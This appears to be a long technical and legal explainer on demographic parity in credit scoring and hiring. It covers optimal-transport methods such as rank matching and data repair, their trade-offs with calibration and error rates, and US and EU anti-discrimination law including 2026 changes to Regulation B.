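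The best predictor under strong parity can't be worse than a constant, because a constant satisfies strong parity too. The worse result here probably comes from how the groups were defined. If each of the four races divides the communities in two, every community belongs to four groups at once, but the theory behind both methods assumes that each belongs to only one. Chzhen and colleagues used only two groups on the same data and reached a much smaller gap than the ordinary model's, with an error of 0.033.

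### Repairing the data instead

If applicants' features have the same joint distribution in every group, then any score a model computes from those features alone also has the same distribution in every group. An organisation that releases data could therefore alter the features once to equalise their distributions, and later users could train whatever model they like on the altered features.

The joint distribution of the features has to match across groups. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has high debts. In group A, the people with high incomes also have high debts, while in group B they have low debts. Each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but a score based on income minus debt is the same for everyone in A and splits B into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half.

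Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, criticise the method of Feldman and colleagues for repairing each feature separately. They instead adjust the features one after another. For each feature, they find a person's rank among people of the same group with the same values of the features already adjusted, then replace the person's value with the one at that rank in the whole population. They tested the method on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, predicting whether people would be arrested again within two years of release. A model that left out race still made very different predictions by race. After the adjustment, the distributions of predictions were nearly identical across races, and accuracy fell only slightly. Johndrow and Lum prefer parity to equal error rates in this setting because arrests are a biased record of who commits crimes.

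Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, move all the features together to the W2 barycentre of the groups' feature distributions. They prove that the best classifier's error rate rises by at most

2√2 × K × √(Σ p_s W2(features of group s, common distribution)²)

where K limits how quickly the chance of a good outcome can change as the features change. The barycentre makes this limit as small as possible. The limit can be very loose, though. With two equally large groups, a K of 1 and a W2 of 0.1 between them, it allows the error rate to rise by 14 percentage points.

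Repairing data usually removes more information than adjusting scores does. Suppose one group lives mostly in the north of a city and the other mostly in the south, and location has nothing to do with repayment. A lender whose model ignores location doesn't need to adjust for it. A data repair must still blur everyone's address, because a later user's model might rely on addresses.

When the groups differ in size, such as four people matched with seven, some people have several partners and therefore several destinations. Del Barrio and colleagues either move each person to the average of their destinations, which leaves the groups slightly different, or split each person into several weighted copies, which makes the groups identical. They tried both methods on five numerical features from the Adult dataset.

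| Model | Original error, ratio of selection rates | Averaged destinations | Weighted copies | Each feature separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.206, 0.50 | 0.218, 0.94 | 0.208, 1.00 | 0.213, 0.94 |
| Random forest | 0.168, 0.48 | 0.227, 1.10 | 0.205, 1.00 | 0.215, 1.09 |

The random forest loses much more accuracy than the logistic regression, though it was the more accurate model before the repair. The ratio is guaranteed to be exactly 1 because del Barrio and colleagues measured it on the same 2,500 people they used to compute the repair. Extending the repair to new applicants requires a rule for feature values that nobody in the sample had. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) constructs one by smoothly interpolating the transport map between the sample points.

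As with partly corrected scores, moving everyone's features only part of the way to the barycentre can leave the groups completely separate, so a later model can still tell them apart.

Del Barrio and colleagues therefore propose random repair, which repairs each person completely with probability λ and otherwise leaves the person unchanged. No model trained on the repaired data can have a gap in selection rates above 1 − λ at any threshold. When applied to scores, random repair adds more squared error than gradual repair, which moves everyone part of the way, but when applied to data it protects against models that amplify small differences. In the Adult experiment with logistic regression, random repair needed a λ of 0.3 to raise the confidence interval for the ratio of selection rates to the four-fifths level, with an error rate of 0.207, while gradual repair needed a λ of 0.55, with an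 error rate of 0.214.

### Boosted trees and faster solvers

Many lenders use gradient-boosted trees, which build a score by adding up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) adds a squared W2 penalty to this procedure. Before each new tree, the algorithm finds the other group's score at each person's rank and gives the tree-building software the penalty's gradient, which is how far and in which direction the penalty would move that person's score. People who end up in the same leaves of the trees have tied scores, for which the gradient is not well defined, so the method uses the effect of raising the score slightly.

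Shilova and colleagues tried 100 random settings for each method and kept the one with the best weighted average of performance (75%) and fairness (25%). For the income tasks, which use Tennessee data, the table shows how well the model ranks high earners (higher is better) and the gap in selection rates at one threshold, in percentage points. For the crime task, it shows the average absolute error and the largest gap at any threshold. All figures are multiplied by 100.

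| Task | Ordinary trees | OT-FairBoost | Rank matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 77.3, 18.5 | 75.6, 1.4 | 74.3, 0.0 |
| Income, by ethnicity | 76.9, 20.2 | 76.3, 4.2 | 74.6, 7.8 |
| Crime rate, two groups | 9.0, 67.0 | 13.3, 9.7 | 14.0, 5.9 |

OT-FairBoost performs slightly better than rank matching in each task, but its overall advantage is clear only in the task with several ethnic groups. In the other two tasks, the difference in the weighted average is within the margin of error. The result is still notable because rank matching needs each person's group at the time of prediction and OT-FairBoost doesn't. The gap of exactly zero for rank matching is doubtful, since chance alone should leave a gap of about one point in test sets of this size. The income tests also use only one threshold, so they don't show whether the trees come close to strong parity.

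On a dataset of over a million job advertisements, the ratio of selection rates rose from 0.81 to 0.94, but the gap between the rates barely changed, from 1.35 to 1.30 percentage points. The higher selection rate must therefore have risen from about 7% to 23%, so most of the improvement in the ratio came from selecting more people. Training took 243 seconds instead of 12.

For a single score, the barycentre has explicit formulas, so a lender has little need for specialised software. Data repair and models with several outputs do need it, and older solvers require all the data at once. *Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* (Montesuma, Bendou and Gartrell, 2025) presents a method that starts from random points and moves them towards the barycentre in small steps, at each step matching them with a new random batch from each distribution. The method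 was 2 to 50 times as fast as solvers that use the full data. The experiments concern adapting models to new kinds of data, so the method's effect on fairness is untested.

### Choosing where to intervene

If the lender is allowed to use each applicant's group when making decisions, adjusting the scores is the best place to start. It takes minutes, leaves the original model unchanged and can reach parity without searching for a penalty weight. The theorem on the accuracy lost to parity also shows that no training method can beat this adjustment when the original scores are as accurate as possible. Real models are less accurate than that, so training with a penalty can sometimes do better, as the results by ethnicity suggest.

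Training with a penalty makes more sense when the lender has group labels for past applicants but not for new ones. The lender should expect to lose more accuracy and should repeat the training with several random starts, particularly with neural networks. It should also compare the result with a constant score before looking at the disparity.

Data repair suits an organisation that controls the data but not the models. However, if later users add even one unrepaired feature, such as a postcode, the groups' scores may separate again. Shilova and colleagues warn that repaired data do not, in general, guarantee parity for every model trained on them. The organisation should therefore ask its users to measure the distance between the groups' final score distributions.

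## Whether group membership may be used to adjust scores

In the five-score example, rank matching turns the same raw score into 0.32 for a member of one group and 0.46 for a member of the other. An applicant who is denied a loan because of this adjustment can argue that the lender discriminated, since only group membership accounts for the difference.

### Treatment and results

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. A lender whose model ignores sex but gives women lower scores risks a disparate impact claim, but if it removes the gap by rank matching, it risks a disparate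 treatment claim.

Unequal results are not unlawful in themselves. Under the traditional US test, as described in *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), the plaintiff first shows that a neutral practice produces unequal outcomes. The defendant then offers a business justification, and the plaintiff may respond by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. In lending, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. A lender whose scores differ between groups because repayment rates differ therefore has a defence. Strong parity is stricter than this test because it ignores repayment.

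A lender can sometimes reach parity by applying the same rule to everyone's scores, without using group membership. For example, if one group's scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the other's are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the lender can make the two distributions match by giving 0.1 and 0.2 one shared score and 0.8 and 0.9 another.

Applying one rule to both groups' scores fails when one group is ahead throughout. Suppose group A's scores run evenly from 0.4 to 0.8 and group B's from 0.3 to 0.7. To reach parity, a common rule that keeps people in order must give the same new score to 0.3 and 0.4, because these are the lowest scores in the two groups. It must also merge 0.31 with 0.41, 0.32 with 0.42 and so on up the scale. The scores between each pair must merge too, and these ranges overlap, so everyone ends up with the same score. To reach parity and still tell applicants apart, the lender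 has to use the group label or find other features that carry some of the same information.

### Colleges, banks and insurers

Zehlike and colleagues discuss three uses of score adjustment. In the first, a college admits the top half of its applicants. Group A's scores lie between 0 and 0.5 and group B's between 0.5 and 1, so the college admits all of B and none of A. If it moves both groups' scores to their W2 barycentre, which runs from 0.25 to 0.75, it admits half of each group. But an applicant from A with a raw score of 0.49 then has an adjusted score of 0.74, while one from B with a raw score of 0.51 has 0.26.

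The second example is a bank whose scores are biased against black applicants and against men, most of all against black men. The bank can correct black men's scores more than other groups' scores.

The third is an insurer in the EU, where the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that sex may not determine insurance prices. Zehlike and colleagues suggest that insurers comply by moving men's and women's risk scores all the way to the barycentre.

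Whether that works depends on the original model. Suppose the model uses sex, and men are charged €40 more than otherwise identical women. If there are equally many men and women and they are alike in every other respect, full adjustment moves a man's €520 premium and a woman's €480 premium to €500. Now suppose the model doesn't use sex, but men's premiums are €40 higher at every rank because men drive more. A man and a woman who drive the same distance in the same car both start at €500. After the adjustment, he pays €480 and she pays €520. The insurer has introduced a price difference based on sex, which the judgment was meant to prevent.

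EU law does not require equal premium distributions for men and women. Zehlike and colleagues quote European Commission guidelines that let insurers use factors correlated with sex if they are true risk factors in their own right. Distance driven would likely qualify.

### Correction before and after scoring

Zehlike and colleagues see two legal uses for partial correction. Neither US nor EU law sets a fixed numerical limit for unequal results, although scholars often cite selection-rate ratios of 80% for the US and 75% for the EU. The closer an organisation comes to parity, the less likely a court is to find indirect discrimination. If a court does find it, the organisation can still justify the practice as proportionate to a legitimate aim, which is easier when the gap is smaller.

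The law also limits how scores may be corrected. Zehlike and colleagues argue that an organisation has more freedom while designing a selection procedure than after candidates have received their scores. At the later stage, EU law rules out automatic and unconditional preference for one group, as the Court of Justice held in *Kalanke* (1995). The researchers conclude that a human must make the final decision and have some freedom to overrule the adjusted scores.

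Human review may not be enough. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a rule that favoured women for promotion, but only over equally qualified men and with room for exceptions. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that favoured less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. In the college example, rank matching puts every applicant in the top half of group A above every applicant in the bottom half of group B, even though those group B applicants all had higher raw scores. The college could defend this only by showing, with evidence beyond the scores themselves, that the raw scores understate group A's qualifications.

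Zehlike and colleagues' legal analysis is out of date for American colleges. It relied on a 2016 Supreme Court decision that allowed universities to consider race as part of a review of the whole applicant. In 2023 the Court ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so a college that adjusted scores by race would now have a very weak legal defence.

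### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate based on race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies it through Regulation B, whose official commentary allows a credit scoring system to use age as a variable but no other protected characteristic. US lenders therefore cannot use rank matching by race or sex.

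Even a scoring system that is allowed to use age may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. In the opening example of eight applicants, moving both age groups to the W2 barycentre would lower the older group's two highest scores from 0.75 and 0.95 to 0.65 and 0.80. If those applicants were elderly, the adjustment would probably break this rule.

Federal policy has meanwhile turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". A year later the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the lending rules to provide that the "effects test", their name for disparate impact, does not apply under the Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

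The CFPB based the change on the Act's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action, as the employment law does with the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". The CFPB found no such phrase in the credit law. Opponents pointed to a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and to a federal appeals court that had accepted disparate impact claims. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them against the proposal.

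The Supreme Court has not decided the question, and a 2024 ruling made clear that courts, not agencies, have the final word on what a statute means. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

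Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. Mortgage lenders still face such claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised them there in 2015 and an agency cannot overturn that ruling. Some state laws also allow them.

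None of this gives lenders more freedom to adjust scores by group. The new rule removes one reason to seek parity but leaves the ban on using race or sex in place. It also no longer lets for-profit lenders use race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition of eligibility for special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to borrow. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes, according to *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (Volkova, 2026).

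### The ban on adjusting employment tests

American employers once used something very close to rank matching. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, reported results on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within three groups: black, Hispanic and other applicants. Applicants at the 70th percentile of their respective groups appeared equal, even if their raw scores differed.

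Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. When selecting people for jobs or promotion, employers may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different thresholds or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban therefore covers both forms of the remedy, adjusted scores with one threshold and raw scores with a separate threshold for each group.

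The employer can still be liable for unequal results, because the employment law recognises disparate impact. It can defend a test with unequal results by showing that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that lacks this defence, or wants to narrow the gap anyway, has to change the test or the model, because it may not adjust the scores by group.

### The best score without a group label

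Without the label, the lender can't look up an applicant's rank within their own group, so the formula for rank matching no longer works. Two people with identical features must also get the same score. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, characterise the most accurate score that satisfies strong parity under this restriction, for two groups. There is no explicit formula, but they prove that the score depends on only two quantities. The first is r(x), the average outcome among people with features x. The second is proportional to

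Δ(x) = P(group 1 | x)/p₁ − P(group 2 | x)/p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the population. Δ is positive when the features are more typical of group 1, negative when they are more typical of group 2, and zero when they are equally common in both. The model never sees the label, but it uses an estimate of it.

The theorem assumes continuous features, but we can solve a small example by hand. Suppose that each group has 100 applicants and that income affects repayment, but whether an applicant lives in the north or south of the city does not.

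| Applicants | Group 1 | Group 2 | Chance of repaying | Best score under strong parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, north | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| High income, south | 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Low income, north | 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Low income, south | 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Each of the two middle rows is equally common in both groups, so it adds the same amount to each group's distribution whatever its score. These rows can therefore keep their original scores. Group 1 has 40 more people than group 2 in the first row, and group 2 has 40 more than group 1 in the last. These surpluses cancel only if the first and last rows get the same score, and 0.6 gives the smallest squared error. Each group then has 20 people at 0.4, 60 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.8.

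The fair model uses location, which an ordinary model would ignore here. It gives high earners in the north a lower score than equally reliable high earners in the south because more of the northerners belong to group 1. Ten of the people whose scores fall by 0.2 belong to group 2, which had the lower scores to begin with.

In the general case, Divol and Gaucher show that the problem is again one of finding a barycentre, but with a different cost. Moving someone from r(x) to a new score y costs

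(r(x) − y)² / |Δ(x)|

A given change in score therefore does the most to close the gap when the person's features point strongly to one group. If the features identify everyone's group with certainty, the solution is the same as rank matching.

Rank matching preserves the order of people's scores within each group. A score that doesn't use group membership can't both satisfy strong parity and preserve this order, unless the original score already satisfied strong parity. The proof assumes that anyone's features could belong to a member of either group.

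1. Suppose a fair score f kept everyone within each group in the same order as r. Within a group, f would then determine r.
2. Every set of features can occur in both groups and gets the same f and the same r in each. The rule that turns f into r must therefore be the same for both groups.
3. Since f has the same distribution in both groups, r would have the same distribution too. But then the original score already satisfied strong parity.

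In the example, suppose the high earners in the south had a 0.75 chance of repaying instead of 0.8. They would keep their score of 0.75 and rank above the high earners in the north, who are more likely to repay but score 0.6.

A lender that can't use the group label may also need different scores for different thresholds. When the label is available, the most accurate fair score also gives the best fair decisions at whatever threshold suits the lender's costs. Divol and Gaucher prove that without the label, this holds only if the best fair decisions are nested, meaning that anyone rejected at a low threshold is also rejected at any higher one. Otherwise, the most accurate fair score gives worse decisions than necessary for at least one threshold.

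Leaving out the label also reduces accuracy. In the example, strong parity adds 0.016 to the average squared error if the lender can use the label and break ties at random, and 0.024 if it has only income and location. If it has only income, it must give everyone a score of 0.6, which adds 0.04. The lender loses more accuracy when the features are less informative about group membership.

### Labels used only in training

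The penalty method of Jiang and colleagues can use past applicants' group labels to train a model that scores new applicants without their labels. Such a model is easier to defend than rank matching, since no rejected applicant can point to someone with identical features who got a better score because of their group. Zehlike and colleagues would place this use of labels at the design stage, where they think the law leaves ample room for it.

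The main American support for that view is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), about a promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. The Supreme Court ruled that the city should not have thrown out the results because of their racial pattern, since it lacked strong evidence that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of all races a fair opportunity. The case was about an ordinary exam, so it supports training with group labels only by analogy. The same is true of the European judgments on hiring and promotion, none of which accepted a model trained with a parity penalty.

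Divol and Gaucher's result weakens the defence. They describe the best label-free score as "indirectly implementing disparate treatment", because it acts on an estimate of group membership. In the example, the lender would have to explain why northerners score lower when location has no bearing on repayment. Regulation B still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies if a lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that added location to its model to reach parity could be accused of this.

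A lender can reduce this risk by using only features that predict repayment independently of group membership. The model may still give those features unusual weights to close the gap between the groups' scores, and, as the example shows, achieving parity with this restriction reduces accuracy more.

The CFPB's reasoning in 2026 also weighs against using group labels in training. It opposed disparate impact liability partly because such liability might lead lenders to consider protected characteristics when they develop their policies, which it regards as contrary to the law's purpose. Opponents replied that the proposal gave no example of lenders doing this, but a parity penalty would be a clear one.

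American lenders may also have trouble getting the labels. Regulation B restricts what they can ask applicants about protected characteristics, and they can't judge creditworthiness using information they are allowed to collect only to test their own compliance. If training a model on such labels counts as judging creditworthiness, lenders might not be able to use the method at all.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems for credit scoring and recruitment. Developers may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so developers should check the current wording before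 relying on this exception.

The exception's 2024 conditions suit a parity penalty better than rank matching, which needs a group label for every new applicant while the model is in use. The exception concerns only data protection, so a developer that meets its conditions must still comply with equality law.

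## What equal score distributions leave unequal

Strong demographic parity compares only groups' scores. A lender can satisfy it and still misstate people's chances of repaying, pick the wrong members of a group, or treat Black women worse than both Black men and white women.

### One score, two repayment rates

In the five-score example, rank matching gives the middle person in each group an adjusted score of 0.46. If the raw scores were calibrated, meaning that they matched people's real chances of repaying, 50% of the people with that adjusted score in group 1 would repay, compared with 40% in group 2.

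Group 1 makes up 60% of applicants, so 46% of all the people with this score repay, which matches the score. The two match at every rank because the adjusted score is the average of the groups' raw scores, weighted by group size. An auditor who pools the groups would therefore find the adjusted scores perfectly calibrated, and would have to compare repayment rates at each score by group to notice the problem. If the raw scores were calibrated, the average gap between the groups' rates equals W1 between their raw scores, which is 0.14 in the example.

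No adjustment can achieve both strong parity and calibration within each group if the groups repay at different rates. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its repayment rate, and strong parity makes the average scores equal. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends this result to scores that are not probabilities. If two groups have the same score distribution but different overall repayment rates, they must repay at different rates at some score.

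Strong parity also conflicts with equal error rates. After the adjustment, the lender selects the top two people in each group at a threshold of 0.5. On average, it accepts 52% of the people in group 1 who would repay and 65% of those in group 2. Before the adjustment, the figures were 52% and 40%, so the adjustment reversed the gap without shrinking it.

The general reason is short. Let b be the share of a group that would repay, T the share of those people the lender selects, and D the share of future defaulters it selects. Then

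selection rate = b × T + (1 − b) × D

If T and D are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by (b₁ − b₂) × (T − D). When b₁ and b₂ differ, the difference in selection rates is zero only if T equals D, so that the lender accepts defaulters at the same rate as people who repay. A score that meets both requirements at every threshold therefore carries no information about repayment.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give an invented example of a bank where 33% of 6,000 experienced workers and 10% of 2,000 young workers repay their mortgages on time. A rule that selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but so would selecting 30% of each group by lottery. A rule that selected 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each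 group would still satisfy equalized odds, but it would select 33% of experienced workers and 17% of young ones.

Strong parity would reduce accuracy even if this bank knew who would repay. If it had to select 10% of each group, it would make no mistakes among young workers but would wrongly reject 23% of experienced ones. If it had to select 33% of each, it would wrongly accept 23% of young workers. Zhao proves that under strong parity the two groups' average errors add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their outcomes, which is 0.23 here. This follows from the triangle inequality, because the distance between each group's scores and its outcomes is at most its average error, and the two groups have identical score distributions. Zhao also warns that a small group can lose accuracy with little change in overall accuracy.

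Calibration and equal error rates can conflict even when parity is not required. As Matsui Smola and Smola recount, ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, labelled Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the score was calibrated. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, only a perfect score can both be calibrated and have equal error rates across groups.

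Bargh and colleagues advise organisations to compare the groups' outcome rates before adopting parity. If the rates differ, one compromise is to limit the Wasserstein distance between every pair of groups to a chosen tolerance, as *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* does, instead of requiring it to be zero.

### Whether to trust the recorded outcomes

Supporters of parity can answer that calibration and error rates are unreliable if the records used to compute them are biased, as when managers underrate one group in performance ratings.

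Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, make this disagreement precise. They separate people's true qualities, which nobody can observe directly, from the recorded features that stand in for them. A college may care about perseverance, for example, but have only a survey in which applicants rate their own. Their two assumptions about the link between qualities and records, which Zehlike and colleagues use to interpret partial correction, lead to opposite policies:

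- "What you see is what you get" means that differences between people in the records closely match the true differences.
- "We're all equal" means that the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' true qualities is close to zero.

The second assumption is that the distance between the groups' distributions of ability is zero, even if their scores differ. If so, the gap in scores comes from the measurement, and removing it treats the groups as their abilities warrant. If the records are accurate and the groups' abilities do differ, removing the gap gives equally qualified people different results because of their group.

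Friedler and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the groups differ, but by less than the records indicate. Full parity then disadvantages the better-qualified group, while the raw scores disadvantage the other. Partial correction suits this case if someone can estimate how much of the gap is real.

"We're all equal" can also mean that a college decides to disregard existing differences between groups when they result from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools. Outcome data cannot refute this reading, because it is a choice about what admission is for. It suits a college that wants to widen opportunity better than it suits a lender. If a borrower defaults because of past discrimination in hiring, the default still costs the lender money and damages the borrower's credit record.

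The argument from biased records is also stronger for some outcomes than for others. Performance ratings depend on a manager's judgement, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. A record of a missed loan payment is usually accurate, even when the causes of the missed payment are unjust. An auditor usually cannot tell from the data alone whether the records are accurate, as *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) also notes, and so needs outside evidence, such as sales figures to compare with managers' ratings. Friedler and colleagues cite research of this kind, which found that some SAT verbal questions worked differently for African-American test takers.

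### The right people within each group

Parity does not restrict who gets the high scores within a group. In the five-score example, suppose the lender gives the adjusted scores to group 2 in reverse order, so that the person with a raw score of 0.10 gets 0.74 and the person with 0.80 gets 0.22. The groups' distributions still match, so W1 is still zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, 65% of the people selected from group 1 repay, compared with 15% of those from group 2.

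An organisation might do this on purpose. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer that invites underqualified minority candidates to interviews, so that the invitations look fair, and then hires only white candidates. Friedler and colleagues reply that an auditor can detect the discrimination by looking at who gets hired. That works for a hiring process with a visible last step, but it doesn't help with the lender, whose final decisions already satisfy parity.

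Kim, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Through Matching*, prove that every model with strong parity implicitly pairs members of one group with members of the other who get the same score. In the reversed example, the model pairs group 1's best applicants with group 2's worst. To avoid such pairings, they choose a sensible one in advance and train the model to reduce the average score gap within pairs. Pairing people with similar features reduced unfairness within subsets of the population. Pairing on outcomes as well gave more accurate predictions and more equal error rates. An auditor can check a model's implicit pairing without retraining it, by comparing the features of people from different groups who have the same score.

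Rank matching keeps the model's ranking within each group, so it cannot produce the reversed order. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines within-group fairness as requiring everyone selected from a group to have a higher chance of a good outcome than everyone rejected from it. Rank matching meets this definition as long as the model's ranking follows those chances. Rules that aim for equal repayment rates among the people selected do not always meet it, even when they are the most accurate rules of their kind.

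However, keeping the order within each group also preserves any unfairness in that order. In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) give an example where women earn 10% less than men at every level of education. A model trained on these data underrates all women in the same proportion, so their order is correct and a separate threshold for women is enough. If employers instead penalised only mothers, mothers would rank too low among women, and rank matching would leave them there. Goethals and colleagues prove that changing the order within a group makes sense only when there is this second kind of bias.

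Many methods change the order within groups anyway. Goethals and colleagues applied several of them to census data on income, with women and men as the groups. For each group, the table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. It also shows the chance that a random high earner in the group scores above a random low earner.

| Method | Kendall's tau, women and men | Chance of correct order, women and men |
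|---|---|---|
| Original neural network | 1, 1 | 0.81, 0.83 |
| Learned features that hide sex | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| Repair of each feature separately | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.82, 0.84 |
| Training against a model that guesses sex | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.83, 0.84 |

The learned features left a gap of only half a percentage point in selection rates at one threshold, but the network selected just 0.5% of people and ranked them no better than chance. The other two methods changed the order considerably and ranked people slightly better than before. Kendall's tau therefore shows only that the order changed, while the last column shows whether the change did harm. Some of the reordering may be due to chance, since retraining a neural network can change the order by itself.

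Neither figure can show that a ranking was unfair from the start if the recorded outcomes share its bias. If the outcomes are reliable, the auditor can check whether some people in a group, such as mothers or part-time workers, do better than others in that group with the same score.

### Parity by sex and by race, but not by both

Suppose a lender scores 400 applicants, 100 in each combination of race and sex. Everyone scores either 0.3 or 0.7. The table gives the share who score 0.7.

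| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| White applicants | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Women and men have the same distribution of scores, and so do Black and white applicants. Strong parity therefore holds for sex and for race separately, but the W1 distance between the scores of Black women and white women is 0.24. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender selects white women at four times the rate of Black women.

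Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) uses a similar example with gender and skin tone. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes earlier work in law showing that anti-discrimination law routinely failed Black women because it treated race and gender separately. It also cites a 2018 test of commercial face recognition systems, which made more mistakes on women with dark skin than on men with light skin. The gap in error rates was as large as 34 percentage points.

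The remedy is to treat each combination of characteristics as its own group. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) defines subgroup parity as independence between the prediction and all the characteristics jointly. Parity for the combinations guarantees parity for each characteristic, because the distribution for women is an average of the distributions for Black women and white women. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves this for a broad class of fairness measures, and also proves that parity for each characteristic does not guarantee parity for the combinations. The guarantee extends to approximate parity under W1, so if no two combinations are more than 0.05 apart, women and men cannot be more than 0.05 apart either.

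Finding enough people is difficult because each additional yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of groups, so an auditor needs twice as many people to measure the distances equally well. The table is for a hypothetical 10,000 applicants in groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Characteristics | Groups | People per group | W1 expected by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
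| 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 64 | 156 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.14 |

Real groups are rarely equal in size. If a combination makes up 1% of applicants, the auditor needs about 100,000 applicants to find 1,000 of its members.

An auditor can start with the combinations of characteristics that are large enough to measure, and shuffle the group labels to see what distances arise by chance. If the distances between combinations are well above both the level expected by chance and the distances for single characteristics, that is a sign of gerrymandering.

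Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' features have different distributions, then for any finite list of comparisons on which the groups match, there is another on which they differ. Many such differences have no bearing on fairness. The theorem gives auditors a reason to choose comparisons carefully, but it doesn't show that every model is unfair.

### Comparing like with like

Some differences between groups may justify different scores. Several criteria allow for this by requiring a Wasserstein distance of zero between other pairs of distributions.

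| Criterion | Distributions that must match |
|---|---|
| Strong parity | The groups' scores |
| Equal error rates at every threshold | The groups' scores among people with the same outcome |
| Conditional parity | The groups' scores among people with the same value of a permitted factor |
| Path-specific fairness | Women's scores, and the scores the same women would get without the unfair influence of their sex |
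| Counterfactual fairness | The groups' scores among people of equal ability |

*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* illustrates conditional parity with a hypothetical lender that approves half of all men and half of all women.

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
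| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The overall approval rates match only because a larger share of women than men have high incomes. At every income level, women's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower. To measure this gap, the auditor computes the Wasserstein distance between men's and women's scores at each level and takes a weighted average. The average here is 0.20, while the overall distance is zero. A large average alongside a small overall distance indicates that the groups' scores differ within income levels despite being similar overall.

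The paper also defines a nested version, in which moving anyone from one income level to another counts as an infinite distance. As printed, this version is infinite whenever the groups' income distributions differ, as they do in this example, so an auditor should use the weighted average.

Conditional parity usually rules out overall parity. If the lender approved 70%, 50% and 30% of applicants at the three income levels regardless of sex, it would approve 40% of men and 60% of women. The lender must therefore decide whether income is a fair reason for approving the groups at different rates. That is doubtful if one group earns less because of discrimination.

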